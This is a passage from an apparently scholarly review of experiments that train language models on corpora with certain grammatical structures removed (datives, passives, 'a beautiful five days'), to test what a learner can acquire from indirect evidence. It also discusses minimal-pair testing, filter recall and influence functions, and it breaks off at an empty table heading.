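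Bazin and colleagues also object that the models with the best BLiMP scores are trained to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. They consider models that predict the next word more plausible as models of people, who produce sentences as well as understand them and seem to predict upcoming words as they listen. With 100 million words of training data, a model that combined both tasks passed 86% of the BLiMP pairs, compared with 75% for a GPT-2 model that only predicted the next word.

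The objection is weaker for the main withholding experiments, because the models in the fifteen-filter study and in Misra and Mahowald's study predicted the next word. A child can also use the end of a sentence to work out what its beginning meant, so learning from the words on both sides is not obviously unnatural.

### From models to minds

Bazin and colleagues distinguish two uses of language models in research on children. A model can serve as an existence proof, as in Misra and Mahowald's study, or as a theory of how the child's mind works. The standard for a theory is much higher, because the model must match children's behaviour under roughly the conditions in which they learn.

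They argue that current models fall short in both roles. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently performed like people, and the models scored lower on the structures used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. Researchers who say that language models have refuted those arguments therefore go beyond the evidence. Bazin and colleagues add that the results do not prove that learners need inborn grammar either.

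Their standard for an existence proof is stricter than Warstadt and Bowman's argument requires. That argument applies to one structure at a time, so a model's failure on yes/no questions does not undermine its success on subject-verb agreement. High scores on every structure would matter for the larger claim that children need no inborn grammar.

Very large models are relevant to a different claim, held by some linguists, that no learner could acquire a grammar from examples alone unless inborn constraints narrowed the possible grammars. These linguists often cite a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Millière explains that the theorem concerns an idealised kind of learning whose assumptions are very unlikely to hold for children, and that the success of language models counts against the general claim. That success does not show that a child could learn a grammar without such constraints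 from the amount of language a child encounters.

### Whether minimal pairs are a fair measure

Nearly all of this evidence depends on comparing the probabilities of sentences, and some linguists reject that comparison as a test of grammar. The dispute began with an experiment in which Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three OpenAI models and 80 people whether individual sentences were correct. The people did better, and the models had a strong bias towards answering yes. Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied that the same models did well when tested by comparing the probabilities they gave to the two sentences in a minimal pair.

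Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, called this a double standard, because people can judge a sentence on its own. They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They looked for the best cut-off for each of 13 models on two sets of sentences, including BLiMP. The best cut-offs classified only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly.

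They also suggested that models may prefer well-formed sentences simply because these are more common in the training text. Filtering removes those sentences, which partly rules out this explanation, but the frequency of shorter word sequences might still account for the preference.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why a cut-off should not be expected to work. The probability of a sentence s depends on how likely people are to express a given message m, and on whether they express it grammatically (g = 1) or make an error (g = 0):

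P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages m and both values of g

If errors are rare and about equally likely for every message, this simplifies for a pair with a grammatical sentence s and an ungrammatical sentence s′:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here ε is the probability of an error, and A is roughly constant and reflects how many different errors are possible. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the message and leaves only the effect of the error, which is the margin that a minimal pair measures.

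Suppose that people mention one moon with probability one in a million and several moons with probability one in a billion, and that an error makes any sentence 100 times less probable.

| Grammatical sentence | Probability | Ungrammatical sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | 10⁻⁶ | The moon emerge | 10⁻⁸ |
| The moons emerge | 10⁻⁹ | The moons emerges | 10⁻¹¹ |

A model with these probabilities passes both pairs. But it assigns "The moon emerge" ten times the probability of "The moons emerge", so no cut-off can classify all four sentences correctly. GPT-2 also assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge".

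Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as they should be if both depend on the same message. Differences in log-probability within pairs also correlated with differences in people's ratings. People had rated each sentence on its own, so this result partly addresses the charge of a double standard.

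When sentences were not paired, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with about 80% for minimal pairs. The two figures are not directly comparable, although the gap looks small. The 75% comes from the best of several scores, some of which correct for length or word frequency, and the two figures cover somewhat different sentences.

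Leivada and colleagues had anticipated the defence that sentence pairs are needed to control for meaning and word frequency. They wrote that if a model needs a matched comparison, it already differs from people. That is a good reason not to call the models' judgments human-like. It matters less for what a learner can learn from text, because a model may have learned a distinction even if its probabilities don't show whether a single sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues add that a fair test has to suit the learner. A model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could not say whether a sentence was grammatical, however much grammar it had learned.

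The defence depends on how well the sentences in each pair match in length, word frequency and meaning. "The woman cleans every public park" and "The women cleans every public park" match closely, but "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain" differ in meaning, so a model may prefer one partly because what it says is more common. In a filtering experiment, such a preference will usually affect the filtered model and the full-corpus model alike, so the change in accuracy is more reliable than either score. But a strong preference can also hide a loss, if it leads both models to pass the pair regardless of what they know about "ever".

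The theory also assumes that a model has learned to estimate the probability of sentences reasonably accurately. Hu and colleagues tested models trained on at least 40 gigabytes of text, far more than a child hears. A model trained on a child-sized corpus will estimate many word probabilities poorly, and may fail a pair for that reason even if it has learned something about the rule.

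## Whether the structure was really absent

When a model trained on filtered text passes a test, researchers conclude that it learned from indirect evidence. This follows only if the filter removed all the direct evidence. A corpus of 100 million words is too large to check by hand, so researchers write programs to find the sentences to remove, and the programs miss some. Researchers also have to decide what counts as an example of the structure, and a model that succeeds under one definition may fail under another.

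### How researchers find the sentences

The simplest way to find a structure is to search for its words. For one corpus in *Unpacking Let Alone*, the researchers deleted every sentence containing "let" or "alone", about 180,000 in all. This kind of search misses almost nothing except misspellings, but it works only for structures that contain a fixed word.

The construction in "a beautiful five days" has no fixed word except the article, so Misra and Mahowald used a program to label each word's part of speech, then searched the labels for an article followed by one or more adjectives, a numeral and a plural noun. The pattern also had to cover phrases like "a measly three to five days".

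Other structures depend on how the words relate to one another, so researchers need a parser to find them. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) studied datives, which come in two forms, as in "I gave the dog a bone" and "I gave a bone to the dog". Their program looked for a verb with a direct and an indirect object, or with a direct object and a phrase beginning with "to" or "for".

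Parsers make mistakes, and repeating a search can give a different result. Dai and colleagues rebuilt Patil and colleagues' fifteen filters with a newer version of the parser. For fourteen structures, the share of the corpus that the filters matched stayed within 0.33 percentage points of the original. For passives, it rose from 2.67% to 4.30%, or by tens of thousands of sentences. If all the sentences matched by the new filter were passives of the tested verbs, the original filter had left more than a third of those passives in the training text.

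### Counting the sentences that escape

If a filter misses some examples of a structure, the model can learn the structure from them and will look better at generalising than it is. Deleting sentences that don't contain the structure has the opposite effect, if any. Researchers who want to show that models generalise therefore write broad searches and accept many wrong deletions. Yao and colleagues, who were removing datives, also deleted phrases like "burning it to the ground", which is not a dative. When they found that their search was missing datives like "So you're telling me this is over?", they deleted every sentence with that kind of structure too.

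A search's recall is the share of real examples it finds. To measure the recall of their search pattern, Misra and Mahowald ran a much looser search, for any "a", "an" or "another" with a numeral and a plural noun later in the sentence. They read samples of the results and checked how many of the real examples in them the pattern had also found. After each of the first two rounds, they rewrote the pattern to cover the examples it had missed.

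| Sentences read | Real examples among them | Found by the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 49 | 29 (59%) |
| 1,000 | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| 1,000 | 18 | 17 (94%) |

The one example the pattern missed in the last round had "pound" where the construction requires "pounds". The pattern found 2,448 examples in the corpus. If it finds 17 of every 18, it missed about 144. But with a sample of only 18, the 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to 73%, and at that rate it would have missed about 900.

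Yao and colleagues read 4,000 randomly chosen sentences that their search had classed as non-datives. They found one dative, "they gave the poor professor divers and sundry medicines", in which the parser had taken "professor divers" for a compound noun. The corpus had about 9 million non-dative sentences, so they estimated the number of undetected datives as

(1 / 4,000) × 9,000,000 = 2,250

This is the best single estimate, although they call it a conservative upper bound. Because the sample contained only one case, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 12,500. Even 12,500 is small next to the roughly 257,000 datives the search found. The sample also left out sentences of five tokens or fewer, so the estimate may not hold for ones like "Give me that".

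Because a random sample is an inefficient way to find something so rare, Yang and colleagues checked the kinds of sentence most likely to contain direct evidence. For yes/no questions, their filtered corpus had about 11,000 sentences with a question mark and at least two auxiliaries. They read 1,000 of these and found no direct evidence. They also read 1,000 sentences with words like "himself". Six of these could help a model learn which noun such a word refers to, including "People like her don't often get themselves murdered".

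An estimated 30 sentences with the structure remain in a corpus of 1.5 million sentences, which the researchers consider negligible. The filter removed 0.067% of sentences, or about 1,000 in a corpus of that size. The remaining sentences are therefore about 3% of the original evidence, or more if many of the deleted sentences did not contain the structure.

A filter that misses a fixed share of examples leaves more of them in a larger corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences like "There are few cars". Removing these sentences lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 68.5% with the smallest corpus, but only from 98.1% to 91.3% with the largest. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples. If it missed the same share each time, the largest corpus had about 80 times as many missed examples as the smallest, which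 could explain the smaller drop. But a model trained on more text may also learn more from indirect evidence, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures which explanation is right.

### Deliberate contamination

Misra and Mahowald could not rule out missed examples, so they tested how much a few hundred would matter. In the full corpus, they replaced 300 of the 2,448 examples with scrambled phrases, using the order "a five beautiful days" in one version and "five beautiful a days" in another. If models could learn a word order from a few hundred stray examples, they should have become better at the scrambled order and worse at the real one. The results hardly changed.

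This is reassuring but not conclusive. The 300 scrambled phrases competed with more than 2,100 real ones, whereas examples that a filter misses have no such competition. Missed examples are also likely to be unusual, and these models learned much more from varied examples than from repetitive ones.

The models trained with all 2,448 examples scrambled into the order "five beautiful a days" provide better evidence. Even if the search had missed 900 real examples, the scrambled ones would have outnumbered them by more than two to one. Yet these models passed about 43% of the tests for the real order, compared with 47% for models trained without either order.

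Yao and colleagues, who were studying which form of the dative a model prefers, used contamination to offset the datives they had missed. English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first, so they would say "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class" and not "She gave the boy who signed up for class it". Most of the missed datives would follow this preference. The researchers estimated that they had missed 2,250, so they took that many real datives, changed each into the other form, and added them to the training text. They estimated that two thirds of the missed datives were like "I gave the dog a bone", so 1,500 of the additions had that form and 750 the form with "to" or "for".

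The text meant to have no datives therefore contained an estimated 4,500 of them. Adding datives is acceptable in a study of preference, because the added ones push the model in the opposite direction from the missed ones, but it would not work in a test of whether a model can accept datives without having seen any. If the search had really missed 12,500 datives, the added ones would have offset less than a fifth of them.

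A more direct check would be to put known numbers of real examples, say 100, 300 and 1,000, back into the filtered corpus. If accuracy stayed the same after adding 300 examples, a similar number of missed examples could not explain the model's success.

### Keeping the corpora the same size

Deleting sentences leaves less training text, and a model may do worse for that reason alone. Patil and colleagues trimmed every corpus to the same number of sentences, which removed about a fifth of the full corpus and still left small differences in the number of tokens.

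Models trained on fewer tokens predicted unseen text less well, with a correlation of about −0.97 between token count and perplexity. But this seems to have had little effect on grammar. Averaged over all tests and filters, accuracy fell by 0.4 points for LSTMs and barely changed for transformers.

Misra and Mahowald avoided this loss by repeating other sentences to replace the removed tokens. When they removed 2,448 examples, the repetition changed very little. When they removed more than 570,000 phrases like "a beautiful", their largest removal, the model trained on a good deal of other text more often, possibly including indirect evidence.

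Yang and colleagues made the comparison corpus by putting direct evidence back into the filtered corpus at its natural rate, while keeping the number of sentences the same. In their smallest pair of corpora, the average sentence had 7.11 words without the direct evidence and 7.13 with it.

Researchers can also delete randomly chosen text from a comparison corpus, as Zhou and colleagues did, and as Misra and Mahowald did for their largest removal. This is probably the best control when a filter removes a lot of text, because both models are trained on about the same amount.

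Deleting a sentence also removes everything else it contained, and none of these methods replaces that content. Yang and colleagues found that their transformers did slightly better on yes/no questions after filtering. They suggest that the deleted questions were unusually complex, and that the simpler remaining text may have made the rule easier to learn.

### Where direct evidence ends

Even a perfect search depends on a definition of the structure, and definitions can differ a great deal.

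| Structure | Narrower deletion | Broader deletion |
|---|---|---|
| "Let alone" | the phrase and close relatives such as "much less" (2,312 sentences) | every sentence with "let" or "alone" (about 180,000) |
| "A beautiful five days" | phrases with "a", "an" or "another" (2,448) | phrases with any determiner, such as "the beautiful five days" (15,781) |
| Datives | "I gave the dog a bone", "I gave a bone to the dog" | also similar patterns, such as "Martha carved a toy out of the piece of wood" |
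| "Himself", "herself" | only in particular positions, such as after a relative clause | in general |

If the deletion is narrow, the model may still have close relatives of the structure to copy. Misra and Mahowald tested this by also removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which had almost no further effect on the models' scores. Yao and colleagues likewise found that models still preferred to put short phrases first after a broader deletion.

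Broad deletions can remove information that any learner would need. A model that has never trained on "let" or "alone" treats both as unknown symbols, so its failure on "let alone" would be weak evidence about its grammar.

Experiments on words like "himself" and "herself" show how the definition of "removed" can decide the result. Patil and colleagues deleted these words only in a few narrow settings and kept sentences like "Mary's brother hurt himself". With these filters, average accuracy never fell by more than three points. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with such words in general. In their largest models, accuracy on pairs like "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" fell from 75.0% to 49.9%, no better than guessing.

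Taken alone, one study suggests that models need no direct evidence for these words and the other that they do, but the two tested different abilities. Patil and colleagues tested whether a model can handle a familiar word in a new position. Sindlinger and colleagues chose structures that they expected models to learn from specific sentences, so that removing those sentences would remove the knowledge. Their models had little opportunity to learn that "himself" is masculine, and a child who had never heard the word would have the same difficulty. Their result therefore does not contradict the claim that models can extend what they know about a word to new positions.

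Under some definitions of direct evidence, the training data may contain none to remove. Yang and colleagues count a sentence as direct evidence only if it supports the correct rule and rules out its competitor. They found such sentences for yes/no questions and for words like "himself", but not for islands, the parts of a sentence where gaps are impossible. Their filter therefore removed no sentences for islands, so their filtered models' success on the island tests shows what models learn from ordinary text, not what they learn when a structure is missing. The researchers acknowledge that some sentences they class as indirect evidence may provide important cues.

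### Checks to look for

The most useful check is an estimate of how many examples remain in the training text, reported with the size of the sample used to make it. Patil and colleagues instead report how many of the test sentences each filter matches. These sentences are short and come from templates, so a parser probably handles them better than it handles Wikipedia. The filter for relative clauses in subjects matched 94.4% of its test sentences. If it did equally well on Wikipedia, and all the sentences it deleted were real examples, about 4,000 examples would have remained in the trimmed corpus.

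A reader should also check whether the result holds under more than one definition of the structure. Yao and colleagues repeated one experiment with a stricter definition, under which the corpus had about 192,000 datives instead of 257,000, and the results were similar. That experiment used a balance of the two forms of the dative, so it does not directly test whether the results of deleting datives depend on the definition.

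## Which remaining sentences teach the structure: datives and passives

Misra and Mahowald found likely sources for "a beautiful five days" by deleting related patterns one at a time. This works when researchers can search for a pattern and remove it. But a model may also learn from the English tendency to put short phrases before long ones, which appears in most sentences. Researchers can't delete all of those sentences, so they have to rewrite the text instead.

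### Short phrases first

The double-object dative puts the recipient first, as in "She gave the boy a book", and the prepositional dative puts the thing given first, as in "She gave a book to the boy". The habit of putting shorter phrases first favours "She gave it to the boy" over "She gave the boy it", but it favours the double-object form when the thing given is a long phrase, as in "She gave the boy a book about the history of trains".

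A model could learn this preference directly, from datives that follow it, or indirectly, from the order of phrases in other sentences. To separate the two, Yao and colleagues trained transformers on versions of an 88-million-word part of the BabyLM corpus, three for each version. They measured a model's preference for the double-object form as

preference = log P(double-object sentence) / n₁ − log P(prepositional sentence) / n₂

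where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two sentences. Dividing by length compensates for the extra "to" or "for". They then compared this preference with the difference in length between the two phrases:

length difference = log(length of recipient) − log(length of thing)

For "the boy" and "it", the difference is log 2 − log 1, or about 0.69. For "the boy" and "a book about the history of trains", it is log 2 − log 7, or about −1.25. If a model puts short phrases first, its preference for the double-object form should fall as the difference rises, giving a negative correlation.

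The researchers built a test set of 2,000 pairs by taking 1,000 datives of each form from text the models had not trained on and writing the other form of each. They also compared the full-corpus model's preferences with ratings that Robert Hawkins and colleagues had collected from people. When averaged for each of 155 verbs, the model's preferences correlated with people's at 0.50, compared with 0.59 for GPT-2, which trained on far more text.

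| Datives in the training text | Correlation with length difference | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| In their original form | −0.43 | −0.174 |
| Each one in both forms | −0.33 | −0.081 |
| All changed to the other form | 0.03 | −0.012 |
| None | −0.24 | −0.048 |
| None, and no similar structures | −0.22 | −0.056 |

The slope is the change in preference for each one-unit increase in the length difference, controlling for the verb and for whether each phrase refers to something living. Every slope differs significantly from zero except the one for reversed datives.

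In the second version, every "I gave the dog a bone" had a matching "I gave a bone to the dog". The datives no longer showed a preference for putting short phrases first, but the models still learned one. In the third, the models trained on more than 130,000 datives in the form that the original writer or speaker had not chosen. This cancelled the preference but did not reverse it, which suggests that the models were also learning to put short phrases first from other sentences.

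The last two versions had almost no datives left. The final version also excluded other sentences with two phrases after the verb, such as "Jack sprayed the paint on the wall", in case models treated them like datives. Removing these other sentences made almost no further difference.

The correlation measures how regularly preference follows length, and the slope measures how strongly. Without datives in the training data, the correlation kept more than half its size, but the slope kept less than a third. The models' preference therefore still followed length fairly regularly, but much more weakly, and direct evidence seems to account for most of its strength.

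Models trained on balanced datives had a stronger length preference than models trained on no datives, although balanced datives are evidence that order does not depend on length. Perhaps a model has to learn what a dative is before it can fully apply a general English pattern to it, but the experiment did not test this.

Length may not be the only factor. Many of the shortest phrases are pronouns, and the analysis did not separate them from other short phrases. A model that has never trained on "gave me a book" might still favour "me" right after the verb because of sentences like "She saw me". Such sentences would also be indirect evidence, but for a narrower tendency than putting short phrases first.

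### Reordering every sentence

In their second experiment, Yao and colleagues reordered phrases throughout the corpus that contained no datives or similar structures. They used a parser to find which phrases depend on each word. In "He uses a fork to eat the green melon from the shop", the phrases "he", "a fork" and "to eat the green melon from the shop" depend on "uses". The researchers sorted such phrases by length at every level of the sentence, in four ways.

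| Order of phrases | What happens to the example | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Short first | he uses a fork to eat the green melon from the shop | −0.064 |
| Short or long first, at random for each word | for example, to eat the green melon from the shop uses a fork he | −0.017 |
| Long first | from the shop the melon green eat to uses a fork he | 0.010 |
| Long first, with each word after the phrases that depend on it | the shop from the green melon to eat a fork he uses | 0.055 |

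The example, like many English sentences, stays the same in the short-first version. Among sentences where the order could vary, 53% were already fully short-first and 16% were fully long-first.

The four corpora contained the same sentences and differed only in word order. None contained datives, yet the models' preferences on the dative test followed the order of their training text. Models trained on short-first text preferred short phrases first in datives, about as strongly as models trained on normal English without datives. When the order was random, the preference almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the part of the preference that remains without datives comes from word order in general.

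The evidence that general word order can reverse the preference is weaker. Long-first text only brought the slope to about zero. The slope was clearly positive only in the fourth version, which imitates languages like Japanese, where verbs come last and speakers tend to put long phrases first. But in that version nothing that depends on a verb ever follows it, while in the test sentences both phrases do. The models were tested on a kind of sentence absent from their training text, so it is hard to know what their preference reflects.

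A model trained on scrambled text might also lack a preference because it learned little overall. To check this, the researchers measured how well each model predicted 10,000 new sentences, reordered in the same way as its training text. The long-first models predicted their sentences better than the random-order models did but had a weaker short-first preference, so overall quality does not explain the pattern.

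### Living things first

English speakers also tend to mention people and animals before objects, which favours "gave the boy a book" over "gave a book to the boy". The models showed much weaker evidence of this preference. When Yao and colleagues analysed each set of models separately, they found no significant overall effect for any version of the corpus, including the original (p = 0.11). A joint analysis of all the models found an effect in the full-corpus models, but it was weaker or absent for most of the altered versions.

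The effect depended on the verb. When the recipient was living and the thing given was not, the models favoured the double-object form for "write" and "bring", as in "write me a letter", but the prepositional form for "leave" and "sell", as in "leave it to me". These differences between verbs were similar, though somewhat weaker, in models trained without datives, which had apparently learned them from other uses of the same verbs. The test also had little variety, because the recipient was a living thing in 95% of the original double-object sentences and 71% of the prepositional ones.

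### What a preference leaves open

Both forms in the dative test are grammatical, so the test shows which form a model assigns a higher probability, but not whether it has learned that "give" allows both. A model could assign a higher probability to the form that puts the short phrase first even if both probabilities were very low. To test for a rule, researchers would need to pair a grammatical sentence, such as "She donated a car to the school", with an ungrammatical one, such as "She donated the school a car".

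Yao and colleagues' results therefore bear only indirectly on the poverty of the stimulus, by showing that transformers can apply a general property of English to a structure they have hardly seen. Exceptions to the passive are closer to the original dispute, because the learner has to learn that a sentence is unacceptable.

### Verbs that resist the passive

"The meeting lasted one hour" is fine, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is not. English speakers have never heard "was lasted by", but that alone doesn't explain why they reject it, because they accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", which most have probably never heard either. An inborn ban on certain passives is not a promising explanation, because the exceptions differ between languages. Kinyarwanda, for instance, allows the equivalent of "Two buttons are had by the shirt".

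In *Testing learning hypotheses using neural networks by manipulating learning data*, Leong and Linzen (2024) looked for the evidence that a learner could use instead. They revised and extended the study in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2026) and came to a different conclusion about one of their two hypotheses.

They began by asking 84 English speakers to rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs on a scale from 0 to 100, then excluded 24 people who had misjudged too many of the other sentences in the survey. Active sentences averaged 88.5 points and passives 66.4. The researchers call the difference in rating between an active sentence and its passive the passive drop. It was 61.9 points for "last", "require" and "take" (as in taking time), but only 8.9 for ordinary verbs like "hit" and "drop".

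The acceptability of the passive varied by degree, and verbs did not divide neatly into those that allow it and those that forbid it. Linguists had listed "emit" and "discharge" among the exceptions, but ratings for their group dropped by only 8.4 points in the passive. "Last" was significantly worse in the passive than "require", although both fit the same sentences. The raters agreed closely. When the researchers split them into two groups, the groups' average ratings had a corrected correlation of 0.92.

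They then trained five transformers on 100 million words of web text and calculated the same quantity from log-probabilities:

passive drop = log P(active sentence) − log P(passive sentence)

In the 2024 version, the models' drops correlated with people's at 0.61 across the 140 sentence pairs. The 2026 version reports a correlation of 0.9 across verbs, significantly higher than for simpler models based on word frequencies. Averaging over a verb's sentences removes much of the noise, so the higher figure means that the models rank verbs much as people do, not that they match people's judgments on each sentence. The models also scored "profit" and "strengthen" higher in the passive than in the active, clearly contrary to people's judgments.

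### Frequency

One explanation for the exceptions is entrenchment. A learner who keeps meeting a verb in the active and never in the passive may conclude that it has no passive. The training text had 683 active sentences with "last" and only four passives, compared with 3,279 actives and 1,146 passives for "drop".

Leong and Linzen therefore deleted all but four of the passives with "drop", kept its active sentences, and trained new models. They did the same with three other ordinary verbs, and matched each in turn to several verbs that resist the passive. The passive drop rose for all four verbs but, on average, did not change for verbs they had left alone. No verb became as bad in the passive as the one it was matched to. The 2024 version also reports that the rise for each verb was about the same whichever verb they matched it to.

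The researchers infer that frequency matters but is not the only source of evidence. The filter may partly explain why the verbs did not change more. It matched passives with an auxiliary or a passive subject, as in "The bomb was dropped", so it would probably have missed shorter phrases like "the bomb dropped by the plane". Leong and Linzen designed it to miss some passives rather than delete sentences wrongly, the opposite of the choice Patil and colleagues made. The models may therefore have had more direct evidence than the count of four indicates.

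Deleting passives also doesn't isolate entrenchment, because it removes examples that show "drop" has a passive. That alone would lower the passive's probability, even if the model learned nothing about the passive from active sentences. To separate the two effects, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the text in up to 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. The more of these sentences the models trained on, the larger the passive drop became. Since no passives were removed, the active sentences must have caused the increase.

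### Meaning

The other explanation is that the passive suits verbs whose object is affected by the action. Dropping a cup moves the cup, but a meeting that lasts an hour doesn't affect the hour. A transformer trained only on text has to learn such differences from the words around a verb, so Leong and Linzen put verbs that sound odd in the passive into sentences written for ordinary verbs. In one of these sentences, a pilot "lasted it into the water".

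In the 2024 version, the researchers changed 30% of the active sentences with an ordinary verb in this way. The passive drop fell by 3.37 points for "last" but did not change significantly for "require" or "take", so they concluded that meaning had no consistent effect.

For the 2026 version, they redesigned the experiment to alter only active sentences with an object, and deleted an equal number of the resisting verb's original sentences to keep its frequency the same. They also replaced "require" and "take" with "cost" and "resemble". With 30% of a verb's active sentences that had an object swapped, its passive drop shrank by 1.25 points on average, compared with 0.19 for unaltered verbs. With 70% swapped, it shrank by 2.53 points, compared with 0.16. They now concluded that meaning does matter.

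This time "cost" and "resemble" changed consistently and "last" did not. The researchers point out that most uses of "last" have no object, as in "expect it to last", so even the larger swap altered only 9% of its uses, compared with 37% for "cost" and 46% for "resemble". This may explain the result, but the finding is not yet secure, because it applied to different verbs when the design changed.

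The result for the invented verb went against the hypothesis. Leong and Linzen had placed the verb either in sentences where the object is strongly affected, such as "The thief robbed the jewelry store", or in ones where it is not, such as "The dog feared the sound of thunder". The hypothesis predicts that the verb would be more acceptable in the passive after training on the first kind, but its passive drop was slightly larger (p = 0.049). The paper's general discussion describes the opposite effect, which the reported results do not support. The two groups of models were also tested on different sentences, so the small difference may have little to do with meaning. The evidence for the role of meaning therefore comes from the swapped sentences.

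### Learning that a sentence is impossible

The passive drop compares two probabilities, so it can grow because the passive becomes less probable or because the active becomes more probable. With the invented verb, both kinds of test sentence became more probable as the models trained on more active examples, but the active stayed further ahead. Any new word becomes more probable as a model trains on it, so the active examples may still have limited the passive's rise in probability. But the result is clearer evidence that the models learned to prefer the active than that they learned to reject the passive.

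Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* by measuring only the probability of the ungrammatical sentence. They studied mistakes like "Mom laughed the baby", meaning that she made the baby laugh. Children produce such sentences and later stop, usually without anyone correcting them. One proposal, called preemption, is that children keep hearing "made the baby laugh" where "laughed the baby" would have worked, and conclude that the shorter form is not allowed.

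The researchers trained transformers on 26 million words of conversations between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, they deleted either every sentence of the "made the baby laugh" type or the same number of the verb's other sentences. If preemption is right, models trained without the "made the baby laugh" sentences should assign a higher probability to sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary" than models that had other sentences removed. For most of the verbs, these models assigned a lower probability.

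Wang and colleagues conclude that the models treated "made the baby laugh" as evidence for "laughed the baby". Verbs like "boil" occur in both patterns, as in "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil", so a model could learn that verbs found in one pattern also occur in the other, and wrongly extend this to "laugh". This would be the same kind of learning that helped Misra and Mahowald's models with "a beautiful five days".

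The researchers deleted few sentences for each verb, from 15 for "smile" to 1,295 for "go". The results for "smile" and "sneeze" reversed when they split the text into words and word parts in a more usual way. When they deleted such sentences for all verbs at once, 7,452 in total, the ungrammatical sentences did tend to become more probable, as preemption predicts, but the effect was generally weak. So the models may learn which sentences are ungrammatical from a pattern's use across many verbs, even if they don't learn it one verb at a time.

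## Tracing the sentences that matter

Each deletion described so far began with a guess about which sentences matter. Such an experiment can test the guess, but it can't find a source that nobody has thought of. Dai and colleagues instead scored every training sentence for each of the fifteen structures in Patil and colleagues' study. The score measured how much the sentence supported the model's preference for the grammatical sentences in the test pairs. For each structure, they then set aside the sentences that matched its filter, took the 60,000 highest-scoring ones that were left, and retrained the model without them.

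### How influence functions score a sentence

The most direct way to measure what a sentence contributes is to delete it and retrain the model. Doing this for each of 2.4 million sentences would take 2.4 million training runs. An influence function instead uses the finished model to estimate the effect of a deletion.

The calculation needs a measure of how well the model knows the structure. Accuracy is unsuitable, because a tiny change in the model's internal numbers usually leaves every pair passed or failed as before. Dai and colleagues therefore turned the margin m, the difference between the two log-probabilities, into a smooth loss:

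loss for one pair = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Here σ(m) is the grammatical sentence's share of the two sentences' combined probability. If the grammatical sentence is twice as probable as the other, its share is 2/3 and the loss is 0.41. The loss approaches zero as the share approaches one. The researchers averaged the loss over the pairs in each test, and then over the tests for the structure, to get a single loss L.

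The next step compares two gradients. A gradient lists how fast a loss changes as each of the model's 67 million parameters increases. The gradient q is for L, and gᵢ is for the ordinary next-word loss on training sentence i. If q and gᵢ point in similar directions, training on sentence i also strengthens the model's grammatical preference. Each sentence pair counts towards q in proportion to the ungrammatical sentence's share, so the scores mostly reflect pairs on which the model is wrong or unsure.

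The last ingredient is the Hessian, H, a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training loss. Where the curvature is high, the rest of the corpus holds the internal numbers in place, and removing one sentence barely moves them. Where it is low, one sentence can move them further. The inverse of H turns the sentence's gradient into an estimated shift in the internal numbers, and q turns that shift into a change in L:

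L without sentence i − L with it ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

N is the number of training sentences. A positive result means that the loss would rise without the sentence, so the sentence helps.

For example, suppose a model with only one internal number, θ, learns the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimising ½(θ − x)² over the four values, which gives θ = 3. The gradient for the value 6 is then 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature is 1. Dividing the gradient by the curvature and by the number of values gives an estimated shift of −3/4 from deleting the 6. This would bring θ to 2.25, while the true average of the other three values is 2. The estimated shift has the right direction and roughly the right size, but it is extrapolated from the finished model.

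For a model with 67 million internal numbers, H would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. Dai and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, had applied to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It treats each layer of the network separately and builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its output. It then corrects the estimated curvature along the main directions of these matrices, and adds a small constant so that the inverse exists. If B is the resulting approximate inverse, the final score is

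rᵢ = qᵀ B gᵢ / √(gᵢᵀ B gᵢ)

The numerator is the estimated effect from the earlier formula, without the constant 1/N. The denominator is the size of the sentence's gradient, measured with the same curvature. Dividing by it stops sentences with very large gradients from dominating the ranking, so a sentence scores highly if it pushes the model mainly towards the grammatical preference, even if the push is small.

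The original formula assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the version used in practice approximates how the finished model would shift if one sentence counted slightly more or less, while the model's other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their current values. A sentence with a high score may therefore not matter when a model learns from scratch, which is why Dai and colleagues also retrained models.

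### Retraining without the top sentences

The researchers used about a quarter of the test pairs to score the sentences in the corpus and kept the rest for testing. The 60,000 highest-scoring sentences made up 2.5% of the corpus. For comparison, they removed 60,000 other sentences of the same lengths and similar average word frequency. They repeated the whole procedure with five models trained on the full corpus from different starting values.

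The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The extra loss is how many percentage points lower accuracy is after removing the top sentences than after removing the matched random ones.

| Structure | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | Top sentences removed | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
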